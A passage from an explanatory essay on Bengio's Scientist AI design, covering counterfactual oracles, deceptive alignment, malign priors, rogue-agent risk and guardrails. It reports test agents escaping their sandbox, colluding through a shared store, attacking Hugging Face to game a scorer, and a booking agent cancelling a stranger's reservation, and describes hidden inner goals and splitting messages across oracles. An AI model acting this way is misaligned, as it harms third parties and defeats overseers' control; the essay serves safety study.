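These were toy programs that learned from data they were changing, which the rules for Scientist AI forbid. The results therefore support those rules, especially the ban on choosing between saved versions by their record after release. They also suggest that the ban would have to extend beyond saved versions. A company might train every predictor on fixed records but each year keep the training recipe whose forecasts had most often come true. Customers might also move to the supplier with the best published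 record. Either practice would repeat the selection between copies on a larger scale, and a developer's training code cannot stop customers from switching.

### Steering that the symmetry permits

The formal definition of consequence-invariance has a gap. The 2026 paper gives the example of a moving counter that steps right with whatever probability the predictor publishes between 25 and 75 per cent. Bengio and colleagues concede that the left-right symmetry in this example does not rule out steering the counter towards zero.

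The concession is larger than it may sound. Suppose a predictor publishes 75 per cent whenever the counter is left of zero, 25 per cent whenever it is right of zero, and 50 per cent at zero. This predictor satisfies the symmetry, and all its forecasts are accurate. In the long run, the counter spends about 78 per cent of its time within one step of zero. If the predictor always published 50 per cent, which would be just as accurate, the counter would typically be about 100 steps from zero after 10,000 moves.

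How much this matters in practice depends on whether the harmful event has a mirror image. If two banks are alike in every respect, swapping them turns "the first bank fails" into "the second bank fails", so a predictor that satisfies the symmetry cannot favour one failure over the other. But the event "one of the two banks fails" stays the same after the swap, so the symmetry does not stop the predictor from steering towards it. In a companion example in the paper, the counter is on a ring and starts at a random point. No position is special, so a predictor that satisfies the symmetry cannot steer to any of them. Few real dangers are likely to have this kind of symmetry.

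The result also depends on the prior. The example assumes that, before release, every set of published numbers is equally likely. In a footnote, the paper considers a prior that assigns probability 1 to the predictor publishing one particular self-consistent set of numbers. Those numbers are the exact posterior, so they pass the test whatever outcome publishing them makes more likely. A predictor trained on years of records about earlier predictors would have a similar prior, though a less concentrated one.

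### Who chooses between two accurate forecasts

Even if the predictor gains nothing from a bank run, someone still has to publish a probability that one will happen. In the 2026 design, the scaffold queries the predictor for the probability of a run if the published figure were 5, 20 or 98 per cent. It searches for a figure that the predictor would still give if that figure were published. If several qualify, it selects one by written criteria, such as the lowest probability of harm.

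Sometimes no figure would still be accurate once published. Suppose people stay at home if the ministry publishes a chance above 50 per cent that an outbreak will grow, and staying at home cuts the chance to 10 per cent. Otherwise they go out, and the chance is 80 per cent. Whatever figure the ministry publishes will then be wrong. In such cases, Bengio and colleagues let the scaffold publish the figure with the smallest error, which here is 50 per cent, 30 points too low.

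This arrangement moves the choice out of the trained network and into code that auditors can read, which is an improvement. But the code then determines whether the savings bank survives, so the system as a whole selects an outcome even though the predictor inside it does not.

The arrangement also requires the predictor to predict the effects of publishing a forecast. The forum post *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a criticism of the 2025 design, argues that it could not. Alarming forecasts and bank failures may occur together because the forecasts cause runs or because forecasters notice weak banks. The post argues that data cannot distinguish such cases without causal assumptions or actions, and that the design excludes actions. A commenter replied that useful assumptions are easy to find, since causes generally come before their effects and people are usually right when they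 describe causes. The 2026 paper adds a modest form of experiment, in which developers set up small situations where a published prediction changes the outcome and include the results in the data. Nobody knows whether lessons from these small cases would apply to a banking panic.

### Asking what would happen if nobody read the answer

Another remedy is to ask the predictor what would happen if no one read its forecast. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) designed this remedy in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* for a much worse case than a disinterested predictor. They assumed that the oracle was arbitrarily intelligent, that it maximised its reward, and that at least one possible answer would lead people to release it.

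In their design, which they call a counterfactual oracle, the system erases a small, random share of the answers before anyone can read them. When it erases an answer, an automatic judge waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle for accuracy. When it does not, the oracle receives no reward and shuts down, and only then do people read the answer. If *F* is the quantity in question, *o* the oracle's answer and *S* a proper scoring rule, the reward is

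*R* = *I* × *S*(*F*, *o*)

where *I* is 1 if the system erases the answer and 0 if it does not. An answer that manipulates its readers earns nothing, because the oracle can earn a reward only when there are no readers. Its best policy is to report the expected value of *F* in a world where nobody sees the report. For the savings bank, that would be the chance of a run in a week without a forecast.

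Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea on 26 fictional companies whose profits would range from 0 to 25 if nobody saw a forecast. If investors saw one, the profit became 70 per cent of that value plus 60 per cent of the forecast. They trained a small neural network only on erased answers, and its error fell to zero on those but not on published ones. For a company that would have earned 6, the network learned to predict 6, and after publication the company earned 7.8. A published forecast of 10.5 would have been correct, because 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. The design removes the incentive to manipulate the world, but it makes published forecasts less accurate.

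This trade-off is worthwhile for warnings. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want self-defeating predictions, because they intend to prevent what the oracle describes. An oracle that is rewarded when its predictions come true, and is free to choose their wording, might instead phrase its answer to be self-fulfilling. The paper also proposes a variant in which erasures happen only inside the system's planning model.

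The original design has practical limits. If the system erases one answer in a hundred, the oracle learns from only one question in a hundred. The judge must also be able to check the outcome, so a question about a medical treatment is useful only if doctors still test the treatment after an erasure. And people must not respond to an erasure by asking a second oracle the same question, because the first oracle could anticipate this and predict a world in which people had read the second one's answer.

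In 2025, Bengio and colleagues adapted the remedy by writing the assumption into the question. A user asks how likely an event is, supposing that the system immediately deletes its answer. No answers need to be erased in practice, but the method fails if the supposition contradicts the data. The probability of *A* given *B* is the probability of both divided by the probability of *B*, and if *B* is impossible, this is zero divided by zero. Any number then satisfies the training objective, and Bengio and colleagues warn that a hidden process could exploit this freedom. They suggest using a second copy of the predictor to predict whether revealing the answer would do harm.

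Neither version of the remedy deals with answers that do harm without making themselves true. The forum post imagines someone asking how to cure cancer and receiving a list of steps that includes building an AI agent to solve the problem. Bengio and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that requests for plans could bring back some of the dangers of agents, because picking highly probable plans might resemble maximising a reward. The 2026 predictor is less exposed because it only returns a probability for a statement that a person or another program has written, but it might still give a high and honest probability that a dangerous plan would work.

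### A goal-seeker inside the network

Fixed records remove one source of steering, but an inner optimiser would be another. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) describes this risk. Training searches for network settings that score well. With some of those settings, the network may itself run a search, comparing possible results against an internal standard and picking the best. A network that must predict chess games, lawsuits and price wars might do better with one general planning procedure than with thousands of separate rules, and training would then strengthen that procedure because it predicts well. But training scores only the answers, and procedures with many different aims could give the same accurate answers on the training data.

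The most troubling version is called deceptive alignment. Suppose the inner optimiser has a goal in the outside world and can tell that it is in training. Whatever the goal, giving accurate answers is a good way to get through training unchanged. Later, when people rely on the system, the optimiser could distort the few answers that matter to its goal, and developers who looked only at the system's scores would still think it was an excellent predictor.

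To predict people well, a system must work out what a cunning person would do, so it needs something like a planning procedure. The dispute is over whether that procedure remains a model of somebody else or comes to control the predictor's own answers. According to the forum post, it probably won't remain only a model of somebody else, because training on human data produces a predictor that can play a malicious character. Contextualisation is a reasonable defence against learning goals by imitation, but a goal could still arise because planning is useful for prediction.

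#### Why an inner optimiser might give itself away

Bengio and colleagues reply that an inner optimiser would be hard to hide. The predictor keeps no memory between questions, which hampers any plan that depends on remembering earlier steps. It must also state the assumptions behind its more considered answers, and training penalises incoherent explanations. A goal-seeking process would therefore have to appear in the explanations or produce a consistent pattern of errors.

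A predictor without memory can still bias its answers consistently, because its network can follow the same rule on every question, such as understating any risk that comes from weaker oversight. It would still need some information about its situation. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues suggested leaving all mention of the AI out of the questions. The 2026 guardrail cannot leave it out, because its questions have to cover what would happen if the system released a particular answer.

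Restricting each answer to a single number also helps less when the predictor gives many answers. Armstrong and O'Rourke warned that two oracles, each allowed to choose only from a short list of harmless messages, could each supply five bits of a ten-bit message and together pick out any of 1,024 messages, including a dangerous one. A single probability given to three decimal places carries about ten bits.

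Training penalises errors only on the questions it includes. In the theory, the training score covers every question that anyone could ask the predictor, but a real training run uses only a sample. An inner optimiser that could recognise when a question came from actual use, perhaps by its date, could answer the whole sample correctly and then give wrong answers in use without being penalised.

#### Whether rarity survives training

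The main reply, from Bengio and colleagues, is that dangerous predictors are rare among equally accurate random networks, whether the danger comes from an inner optimiser or from something else. They compare only networks with similar scores because training can find networks that are rare among random ones. For example, a network that can forecast elections is vanishingly rare among random networks, but developers expect training to find it. Bengio and colleagues argue that nothing in training favours the dangerous networks over others with similar scores.

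An appendix to the 2026 paper makes this more precise. Within a band of similar scores, the fraction of dangerous predictors after training is at most

exp(*K* + *K*₀ + log *N* − *d*Ψ)

The term *d*Ψ measures how rare dangerous predictors would be if the networks were spread evenly over the band. *N* is the number of error patterns that could cause the harm, and *K*₀ allows for an uneven spread of starting settings. *K* measures how much training can concentrate on dangerous networks through features that it responds to, such as the size of its corrections.

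The 10^−780,000 in the paper's geometric picture corresponds to a *d*Ψ of about 1.8 million. According to the paper, *K* should grow with the number of coordinated errors, not the number of possible questions. Even a *K* of 10,000 would make almost no difference.

The definition of *K* allows a much larger value. *K* is the logarithm of the largest factor by which any one feature that training responds to can raise the chance that a network is dangerous. Suppose that running an internal search is such a feature, and that half of the networks that have it are dangerous. *K* is then large enough to raise the fraction of dangerous networks from its starting value to one half, however tiny that value was. According to the objection about inner optimisers, training may favour such a feature because it improves prediction. Anyone who assumes that *K* is small is therefore assuming that the objection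 is wrong. The paper acknowledges that consequence-invariance does not make *K* zero.

The symmetry doesn't help much here either. It prevents training from favouring a network that seeks heads over one that seeks tails, but it doesn't make networks with goals less likely. If almost any goal gives a capable system a reason to resist control, as argued in the case against agents, it matters little which goal the network has.

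Bengio's group also suggests that a network's starting settings may be favourable. If an untrained network puts every probability near 50 per cent, it starts far from rating a harmful answer as safe. But the guardrail blocks an answer only if releasing it would raise the estimated odds of harm. If the predictor gives 50 per cent whether or not the answer is released, the estimate doesn't rise and the guardrail lets the answer through. A half-trained network that had learned a great deal of chemistry, but little about the effects of its own answers, would pass thousands of harmful answers because of this one gap, even without an inner goal.

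The rarity argument therefore works well against the fear that independent mistakes will happen to combine to cause a catastrophe, but it works poorly against the fear that a single feature, useful for prediction, produces all the mistakes together. Experiments on trained predictors could show whether such features arise.

### Goal-seeking beings in the prior

An inner optimiser would be a flaw in the network's approximation to the posterior. In 2016 Paul Christiano raised the more radical possibility that the posterior itself could be unsafe when the prior favours simple theories. Under such a prior, each extra bit in a theory's description halves its starting probability.

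A very short program can describe an entire universe, and some of these universes would in time contain intelligent beings with goals. The beings might work out that someone elsewhere was making important decisions with a simplicity prior, and might arrange part of their world to reproduce that person's data. The theory "run this universe and read off that part of it" would then fit the data as well as the true theory does, but the beings would control what it predicted next. They could keep its predictions accurate until a false one would serve their goals.

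This matters only if the strange theory is about as short as the ordinary one, or shorter. It might be, because the ordinary theory has to state the laws of physics and also specify where in the universe the data come from, which could take many bits. The beings might need fewer bits to identify the same data if they concentrated on places where important decisions are made.

Bengio and colleagues reply that instructions for an agent, including its goals, add bits to a theory, and each bit halves the theory's prior probability. Ten bits would cut it by a factor of 1,024, and an elaborate agent would need many more. They add that such instructions would probably make the theory worse at predicting the data. A network with limited computing power would also have to use some of it on the agent's plans, which would make it less accurate elsewhere.

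The factor of 1,024 is correct, but it applies to a theory made by adding an agent to an honest one. If the honest theory takes 1,000 bits and the version with an agent takes 1,010, the prior favours the honest theory by 1,024 to 1. In Christiano's argument, the agents arise from simple laws instead of being written into the theory. If that theory took 990 bits, the prior would favour it by 1,024 to 1. Data could not correct this while both theories predicted every observation equally well. The reply therefore depends on the honest theory being shorter, which is the point in dispute.

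The point about computing power is stronger, because simulating a universe until intelligent life appears would take far more computation than any real network has. A network in training would therefore be very unlikely to use such a theory. But this protection weakens as computing power grows, which is in tension with the same 2025 paper's claim that Scientist AI becomes safer with more computing power.

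In 2026, Bengio and colleagues added that a posterior can include theories about malicious agents without being an agent. If such a theory came to dominate, people could discover it by asking the predictor to explain the data. A theory that correctly described a malicious agent would also predict the harm the agent would do, and the guardrail would then withhold more answers. This works for an ordinary malicious agent, such as a fraudster whose existence explains some odd bank records, but not for beings who control the theory's predictions, because they would also control the predictions of harm that the guardrail relies on.

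Another requirement in the design offers some protection, although the paper does not present it as an answer to Christiano. Every future event must follow the same causal mechanism as some past event. This makes it harder to construct a theory that behaves well until a chosen moment and then changes, but it doesn't rule such theories out, because a single unchanging mechanism can take the date as an input, as in the rule "Tell the truth until 2040."

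This is the most remote of the three dangers for any system that people could build soon. Bengio and colleagues said in 2025 that it needed more research. It most weakens the fallback argument, that a predictor becomes safe as it approaches the posterior. Both that argument and the main theorem use the posterior as the standard for measuring danger. If the posterior were under hostile control, greater accuracy would bring the predictor closer to a dangerous target, and comparing the predictor with the posterior would not reveal the danger.

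## The case that one uncontrolled agent is enough for catastrophe

Suppose LawZero succeeds completely, and its predictor has no hidden goal, a sound prior and forecasts that steer nobody. People elsewhere could still build an agent, lose control of it and suffer a disaster that the predictor did nothing to cause or prevent. The argument has four premises:

1. Someone builds capable agents.
2. At least one of them escapes human control.
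3. It can do irreversible damage before anyone stops it.
4. A predictor does not act, so it cannot stop the agent by itself.

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2019) described a more general danger of this kind. The hypothesis is that at some level of technology civilisation almost certainly suffers devastation unless it has first left its "semi-anarchic default condition", in which there is little preventive policing, little global governance and people have very different motives. In one of his examples, home biology tools let anybody with basic training kill millions. Even if almost everyone behaved well, one person who didn't would be enough to cause a catastrophe. In the argument about AI, the exception is one uncontrolled agent among many obedient ones.

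### Twenty agents and a thousand predictors

A short calculation shows why safe predictors do not offset dangerous agents. If each of *n* agents independently has a chance *p* of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If twenty agents each independently have a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99^20, or 18.2 per cent. With ten agents it is 9.6 per cent. Adding a thousand perfectly safe predictors changes neither figure, because each one multiplies the chance of no catastrophe by 1. If each predictor instead had a one in 100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe by itself, the figure for twenty agents would rise to 19.0 per cent.

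Replacing ten of the twenty agents with predictors would reduce the risk to 9.6 per cent. Halving each agent's chance of causing a catastrophe, perhaps with guardrails, would reduce it to 9.5 per cent. Predictors therefore lower the total risk only if they replace agents, make agents less dangerous or help people survive an agent's failure.

The 1 per cent figure is invented. It is the chance that an agent escapes control multiplied by the chance that an escape ends in catastrophe, so 10 per cent for each would give 1 per cent. Someone who expects half of all agents to escape at some point, but only one escape in a thousand to end in catastrophe, gets 0.05 per cent per agent and about 1 per cent for twenty agents. People who agree that agents will often escape can therefore still disagree widely about the danger.

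Real agents would not fail independently, because many are copies of one model, and different companies train their models on similar text by similar methods. If one failure is enough for catastrophe, this correlation lowers the risk. In the extreme case, all twenty agents share a single flaw, so either all of them fail or none does. Each agent still has a 1 per cent chance of failing, but the chance that at least one fails drops from 18.2 per cent to 1 per cent.

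The opposite can be true if working agents can contain a few failures. Suppose they could always contain one or two failures but never three or more. Independent failures would then cause a catastrophe about 0.1 per cent of the time, which is the chance that at least three agents fail. A shared flaw would cause a catastrophe 1 per cent of the time, because no working agents would be left to respond.

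### The Hugging Face incident

The best evidence about escape comes from July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test, called ExploitGym, requires a model to exploit a weakness in software and retrieve a "flag", a string of data that proves it got in. OpenAI had tried to keep the agents off the internet and, in this test, apart from one another. It had also left out some of the safeguards in customers' versions, to measure the models' full capabilities.

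Some of the tasks may have had no solution. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models. Agents stuck on such tasks discovered that they could leave messages for one another in a shared software store, and 93 per cent of the tasks they discussed there were from the unsolved group.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research to work at OpenAI for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. METR looked separately at 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours before the attack began. More than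 90 per cent of them quickly joined in, although they acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task.

According to the technical report that OpenAI published alongside its summary, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from running code on one server to having administrator-level access across several groups of servers in under 13 hours.

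Accounts of the motive differ slightly. The agents had worked out early on how to produce the correct flags, but they believed that an automated scorer would also check how they had obtained them. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI and Fortune (2026) put more weight on a search for solutions to the tasks. The attack was pointless in either case, because OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how the agents had obtained the flags.

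The incident strongly supports the premise that an agent will escape control at some point. OpenAI, a leading developer, lost control of hundreds of agents, which then attacked a company that had no part in the test. The agents regained internet access on 8 July, but OpenAI did not detect the intrusion into its own systems until 19 July. It connected the intrusion to the Hugging Face breach the next day, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the breach.

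Ordinary use might be less dangerous than the test was. In an evaluation that OpenAI built afterwards, the models' tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software. OpenAI also found that its monitoring of agents' reasoning, had it been running, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. Both findings are OpenAI's own and were made with hindsight. By a naive calculation, a hundredfold reduction would still leave seven of 700 attackers, more than the single agent that would be enough for catastrophe on this argument.

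The incident is a reason to raise the estimated chance of escape in the earlier calculation, but it is much weaker evidence about how often an escape would end in catastrophe. OpenAI stopped the tests, shut the models down and locked away their weights, the internal settings that make up a model. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's report, told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously. METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded the question of whether the agents would have done more serious harm in other circumstances.

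### Why agents misbehave

Whether escapes become more serious depends partly on what causes them. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026), Bengio traced such behaviour to the two main stages of training. Models first learn to imitate text by people pursuing goals, so they reproduce some of those goals. They then go through reinforcement learning, and afterwards they keep behaving as if rewards were still coming. Bengio uses words such as "seek" as shorthand for this behaviour, without claiming that the systems are conscious.

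On this account, a larger model trained for longer is better at finding actions that achieve its goals, including ones its developers did not foresee or want. These may include self-preservation and seizing control, as in the 2025 argument against agents. Agents whose goals overlap also have a reason to communicate and work together. Bengio presents these claims as hypotheses. He expects misbehaviour to become more serious as capabilities grow, unless developers change the principles they use to train their most advanced models.

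OpenAI's findings fit much of this. The company had trained the main model in the incident to be highly persistent and to collaborate with other agents. During a training run that contributed to the model, agents increasingly searched for hidden files and test code, and training then reinforced the habit. OpenAI believes the unauthorised messages grew out of training in which it had let agents work together.

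The agents' cooperation is harder to explain as the pursuit of individual reward. METR found that some agents ran experiments for the group that were likely to make their own tasks fail. But the agents that recruited them often chose agents with little budget left, and told at least one that it had no score to lose. Such an agent gave up very little by helping. METR also observed a general inclination to help "peers", which might come from imitation, training in groups, or both.

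OpenAI and Bengio draw different lessons from the incident. OpenAI is adding training that rewards an agent for stopping when it recognises that a task is broken, and for distrusting instructions from unauthorised sources. If Bengio is right, this training may correct the habits seen in July without removing the tendency that produced them. The incident is not enough to show who is right, because METR did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training, and OpenAI's explanation is its own reconstruction of its failure.

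### How soon others could run a comparable agent

OpenAI could end the incident because it controlled every copy of the models. Nobody could do this with an open-weight model, because anyone can download and run it and the developer cannot recall the copies. Users can also remove its safeguards.

The best open-weight models are a few months behind the best closed ones. In May 2026, Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson reported for the research organisation Epoch AI that open-weight models had trailed by four months on average since January on its Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. The gap was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

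The lag seems to be somewhat longer for attacks on computer systems. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, puts it at six to seven months as of October 2026, when the leading open-weight model was GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found that the previous version, GLM-5.2, performed about as well as a closed model from four months earlier on narrow tasks and one from seven months earlier on longer exercises. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months for earlier open-weight models. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable in this field than the strongest closed American models, though probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out.

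With a lag of four to seven months from July 2026, a comparable open-weight model would appear between November 2026 and February 2027. This range is rough because the estimates compare released models, whereas the main model in the incident was an internal prototype that may have been ahead of them. Public tests can also overstate the abilities of a model whose developers prepared it for those tests. Still, OpenAI expects many outside models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable capabilities soon.

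A small group that downloads the model may still be unable to repeat the incident, because it could run far fewer agents than OpenAI did. OpenAI launched tens of thousands, and those that drove the attack used an unusually large amount of computation. But the premise is only that someone builds capable agents. A company or a government could do that, and OpenAI already has.

Some of these people may not try to keep control. Bengio and colleagues observed in 2025 that an operator might deliberately release an agent that preserves and copies itself, either without understanding the risk or because they think the expected profit or damage is worth it. Others might do so because they want AI to replace humanity. Such people may be very rare, but as access to capable agents spreads, one of them is more likely to have one.

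### Damage that outruns the response

The premise about irreversible damage is the least certain of the four. It depends on the offence-defence balance, which is how hard great damage is to cause compared with how hard it is to prevent or repair. Bengio and colleagues argue that friendly superintelligent systems would not guarantee protection against a rogue one, meaning one outside human control. Their example is a biological attack, which a rogue system could prepare in secret, whereas a vaccine can take months or years to develop.

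The difference in timing matters because an epidemic grows while people prepare. An outbreak that began with 100 cases and doubled every week would pass a million cases after fourteen weeks and 100 million after twenty. A friendly AI might design a vaccine in a day, but people would still have to test, manufacture and deliver it. More intelligence can only partly shorten those steps.

No real outbreak doubles for so long, however, because people stay at home, officials close ports and survivors become immune long before there is a vaccine. An attack that killed millions might still leave civilisation able to recover. The example shows that defence can be slower than attack, but that isn't enough to support the argument if "catastrophe" means the end of civilisation.

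Damage to computer systems is often easier to repair. Hugging Face could replace its stolen passwords and keys, and OpenAI could rebuild its servers. But attackers can have a timing advantage here too. When a software company publishes the code for a security fix before it sends the update to users, attackers can study the fix to find the weakness. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had used such fixes to build working attacks for six releases of the Firefox browser, at about $1,000 each. Companies could remove much of this advantage by sending updates sooner after they publish the code.

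The economist Robin Hanson doubted that the world is becoming more vulnerable in the way Bostrom's examples might suggest. In a reply also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, he said he had not yet seen a data series showing that small groups could do more and more damage with guns, germs, hacking or other means. He also warned against basing policy on extreme but very unlikely cases, since lawyers have found that such cases make bad law.

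Hanson's demand for data is reasonable, and the Firefox result does not meet it because one price at one time does not show a trend. Bostrom's examples show that a vulnerable world is possible, but he does not claim that ours is one. However, the past record covers damage done by people, who are limited in number and skill. It would be a poor guide if agents could supply many skilled attackers, as the argument predicts.

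Present agents may be too weak for a catastrophe of this kind. In July 2026, during the period that METR studied, hundreds of them worked for days without finding a general way to fool the scorer. They sometimes came into conflict over shared resources, and several crashed their own machines. This is good evidence that the danger was limited at the time, but weaker evidence that it will stay limited in later years. AISI reported that two models released in April 2026 had made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability since it began testing.

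### Whether other agents would contain it

Other agents might notice a rogue agent's attack, warn their operators and help to stop it, and they would probably far outnumber it. This objection to the single-agent argument holds only if those agents are willing to resist the rogue, able to detect it in time and free to act.

The incident gives mixed evidence about willingness. Some agents left the message board after concluding that the others were doing something unethical, and some took destructive action to stop a transfer of private data. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code at Hugging Face, but continued after another agent wrote "GO" and set a six-minute deadline, which it took as permission. In this case contact with other agents spread the failure instead of containing it.

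These agents came from the same developer, most of them ran on the same model, and many shared an interest in fooling the same scorer. Agents from different developers, working for different people, might be better at checking one another. Hugging Face, for example, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during the breach, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argued that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic of releasing dangerous capabilities openly, called this overstated, telling The Next Web that criminals can change tactics in a week and a hospital cannot.

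Defenders would also have more computing power, at least at first. How much this helps depends on whether they can share their work. Suppose they have a hundred times as much as the attacker but must protect a thousand separate systems. If they divide it evenly, each system gets a tenth of what the attacker can use against any one of them. But if all thousand systems run the same software, a single fix protects them all, and the defenders can use all their computing power to find it. Software fixes can often be shared this way, whereas every person needs a separate dose of a vaccine.

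An attacker's computing power can also grow. In July the agents took over a customer's program running on Modal, a cloud computing service, and used it to reach other systems. They also ran their own code on Hugging Face's servers.

Stopping one group of agents does not necessarily end an attack. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal OpenAI model found keys and code left from the earlier activity and used them to regain administrator access to the software store.

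Steven Byrnes's *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (2022) gives several reasons why good artificial general intelligences (AGIs), meaning AI systems with broad abilities comparable to a person's, might fail to stop bad ones. Attack may be easier than defence, the good systems may lack resources, and people may not trust them enough to let them act. Lack of trust would be a serious handicap, because a friendly agent that detected an attack on a hospital would need the hospital's permission to change its computers, and the attacker would act without permission.

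Byrnes doubted that better cybersecurity, global coordination or a more resilient society would solve these problems. He thought the only feasible remedies might be extreme. People could forcibly prevent anyone from building AGI, create a massive defence system, or rely on friendly AGIs that people cannot correct or switch off. The last option would give up the control that people were trying to keep. His pessimism goes further than the evidence supports, because nobody has measured the offence-defence balance for systems that do not yet exist. But he identifies a real gap in the hope that good agents will win by outnumbering bad ones, since they could still lose if they had to wait for permission to act.

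### Whether small failures would come first

Another hope is that agents will fail early, when they can do only limited harm, and that people will learn from those failures. OpenAI called the July incident a "warning shot" and has since required monitoring of agents' reasoning whenever it trains or tests its stronger models with tools. After an alert of the most serious kind, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company also held back some of its training runs.

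But warnings also preceded the July incident. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed several and failed to act on them. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents had reached the internet without permission by 26 May, and at about that time an internal team saw some of this activity and some of the messages. The report also describes a security alert on 27 June that led staff to an ExploitGym test in which agents were using the software store to communicate. The staff on call advised that they did not need to stop it.

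On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the store. Staff then found that agents had gained administrator access. They closed the route the agents had used, but the people leading the response did not understand why the message board mattered. Tests resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents had found another way to reach the internet and leave messages.

Early failures therefore help only if the people who see them recognise their significance, report them and have the authority to stop the work. OpenAI's staff had about six weeks between the first observations and the attack. They fixed one weakness in the software, but the agents still tended to look for others.

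Learning from failures also works better for some agents than for others. The July agents wrote openly about cheating in the reasoning that investigators later read. An agent that behaved well until it could succeed would leave no small failures to learn from, and deceptive alignment poses the same problem inside a predictor. A warning at one company also protects the world only if others act on it, including people who run downloaded models and have no security team.

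### What a predictor can do once an agent is loose

The premise that a predictor does not act is true by definition, but people can act on its predictions. In the port city, a predictor could estimate how likely it is that someone released the disease deliberately, which measures would slow it and which vaccines are worth testing first. Good answers could speed up the response by weeks, which could save many lives in a fast outbreak. The calculation with twenty agents leaves out this benefit because it treats the chance that a failure becomes a catastrophe as fixed.

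Predictors could also make matters worse, because accurate answers about where a city's defences are weak would help an attacker as well as the health ministry. If both sides can use the same predictor, it may favour either one, and nobody has good evidence about which.

Before a predictor can help stop an attack, someone has to ask it the right question, believe the answer and carry out a response. The July agents took less than 13 hours to spread through Hugging Face's systems, while OpenAI took eleven days to notice anything was wrong. OpenAI's staff would probably have taken as long to ask an honest predictor about an attack. Defenders could save time by using the predictor in a guardrail, but a guardrail protects only against agents whose operators install one.

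## The case for using predictors to hold agents in check

An agent has to choose actions, but a system that checks those actions only has to predict what they would cause. Bengio (2025) based the case for guardrails on this difference in *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*. Companies already run monitors on their AI systems, but he expected very capable agents to defeat weak monitors. A monitor that was also a capable agent might deceive the people relying on it. A predictor without goals could provide the same knowledge and would have no reason to lie.

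If he is right, predictors could make the world safer even while people keep building agents. A guardrail also works at the agent's speed, because it checks each action before the agent takes it rather than after somebody notices the damage. OpenAI found in hindsight that monitoring would have given early warning of the Hugging Face breach, which suggests that supervision can help.

LawZero intends to use Scientist AI first as a guardrail. It plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check* (November 2026). For now, the evidence for this use comes from the design and from tests of guardrails that other researchers have built from ordinary language models.

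### From a proposed action to a decision

In 2025, Bengio and colleagues described the check in three steps. Suppose an agent at the port city's health ministry proposes publishing the home addresses of infected dockworkers so that neighbours can avoid them. The ministry's safety rule is "Do not seriously harm residents."

1. The predictor generates plausible readings of the rule. "Harm" might cover only physical injury, or also the loss of work and privacy, or distress as well.
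2. It estimates the probability that the action would violate at least one of these readings.
3. The scaffold blocks the action if that probability is above a threshold.

Suppose the chance of a violation is 2 per cent on the narrowest reading, 70 per cent on the middle one and 90 per cent on the broadest. Anything that violates a narrower reading also violates the broader ones, so the chance of violating at least one is 90 per cent, and a threshold of 50 per cent blocks the action. The result could be different if the chances were averaged, with each reading weighted by how likely it is to be what the ministry meant. With weights of 60, 30 and 10 per cent, the average would be 31 per cent and the addresses would be sent.

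The stricter method stops an agent from relying on a convenient reading of a vague rule. But it can also block nearly everything, since even closing a school distresses somebody. The designers therefore have to decide when a reading is too far-fetched to count. The 2026 version seems closer to averaging, because it includes the ambiguity in the predictor's probability, and more plausible dangerous readings raise the estimate more.

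The designers also have to define harm. Bengio and colleagues concede that a definition able to withstand optimisation would arguably solve the alignment problem, which is how to get AI to pursue what people intend. They reply that their definition can be imperfect because it affects only the guardrail and their analysis, not the predictor's training. This reply is good for a predictor that answers questions but weaker for an agent that searches through many possible actions, because the search may find harms that the definition omits.

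Lu and Bengio recount a small case of this kind. An Australian man asked an agent whether it could move him up from fourth place on the waiting list for a gym class. The agent found that the booking system did not check who was cancelling a reservation, and it removed the person at the front of the list. The man had not asked for this and told the agent to reverse it, but the agent could not. A guardrail that checked only for mass casualties would have approved the cancellation, though one with a rule about other people's bookings would probably have blocked it.

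In the layered system that Lu and Bengio describe, an agent might propose installing a software patch to repair a fault. The predictor could estimate the chances that the patch will work, interrupt an essential service or introduce a new weakness. The surrounding code could then allow the action, add restrictions, return the plan for revision, refer the decision to a person or switch to a safer procedure. Separate software would check facts, such as whether the agent has permission and the right target.

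Those separate checks matter because the predictor works from the information the scaffold gives it. In three incidents that Anthropic disclosed in 2026, agents were told in their instructions that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the test machines online. Even an honest predictor that received only those instructions would probably have expected no harm to real organisations.

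### Measuring the added risk

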